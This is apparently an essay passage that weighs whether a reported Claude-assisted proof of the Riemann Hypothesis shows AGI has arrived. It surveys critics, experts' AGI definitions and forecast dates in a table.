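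In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived. If it had, he argues, Claude wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months (six weeks, according to the BBC). That standard is too high, because no mathematician proved the hypothesis alone in 167 years, and we don't consider people unintelligent for needing a collaborator.

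Marcus has a better case if he means that choosing a promising approach is a separate skill that Claude lacked. In August, someone at Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Anthropic acknowledged that it produced only a related theorem. Three months later, Claude succeeded with Alpöge's guidance. But Alpöge may also have had a stronger model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from his guidance. A fair test would give the same model several unsolved problems, with and without an expert to guide it.

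### What a proof says about general ability

The proof makes it very hard to argue that LLMs only repeat what they have read. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed earlier AI proofs as rapid recombination of known techniques, citing the mathematician Terence Tao on a set of much less famous problems. That may also be true of this proof, which nobody has yet fully understood. But most human mathematics also recombines known techniques, and this proof solved a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. By Chen and colleagues' standards, it is evidence for their top tier, at least for a person and a model working together.

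The proof is much weaker evidence of breadth, because Lean can check every attempt automatically. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Even if he is right, the proof is little evidence that AI can manage a team or comfort a patient.

Some mathematicians deny that the proof serves the purpose of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people understanding. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the question in mathematics is why something is true, and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Whether the Lean code counts as a proof depends on how the word is defined,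 but explaining it is a test of Claude's ability, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Claude's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called unreadable. Mollick had the same problem, on a far smaller scale, with Fable's 182-page paper.

On 22 November, after Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning cars that can drive anywhere a person can. NDTV (2026) reports that he also said robots can't come close to doing the tasks that an eight-year-old can do without training. His examples are a fair answer to Musk, though they don't make the proof less impressive.

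### Surveys and forecasts

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known survey on scaling in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question didn't distinguish between the narrow and broad senses of scaling, and the respondents answered it before almost all the results in this section came out. It was also about whether a particular method would work, not when AGI would arrive, so someone could agree with the 76% and still expect new methods to produce human-level AI within a few years.

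Forecasts of dates depend heavily on what counts as AGI.

| Who | What counts as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Broad and deep competence, as in an individual person | Already here |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
| The same institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median) |
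| Huang, September 2026 | Not defined | Already here |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | All the cognitive abilities that people have | 2028 or 2029 |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute's two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree by then that it has arrived. Hassabis has brought his date forward several times. In May 2026 he still suggested about 2030, but in October he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide.

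Hassabis disagrees with Chen and colleagues mainly about how to define human-level AI. They could accept that today's systems have the gaps he lists, because they don't require a system to learn as people do or to be free of errors.

He and the institute's experts both have a demanding standard in mind, but their dates are about twenty years apart because they expect very different rates of progress. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Progress in mathematics has been underestimated too. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the Riemann hypothesis no closer to a solution than the week before. According to Yudkowsky, a week before Alpöge released his proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. But a computer can check work in mathematics,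 and the institute's definition covers every desk job. An expert whose forecast for a proof was nine years too late could still be right that AI will take decades to match the best lawyers, teachers and managers.
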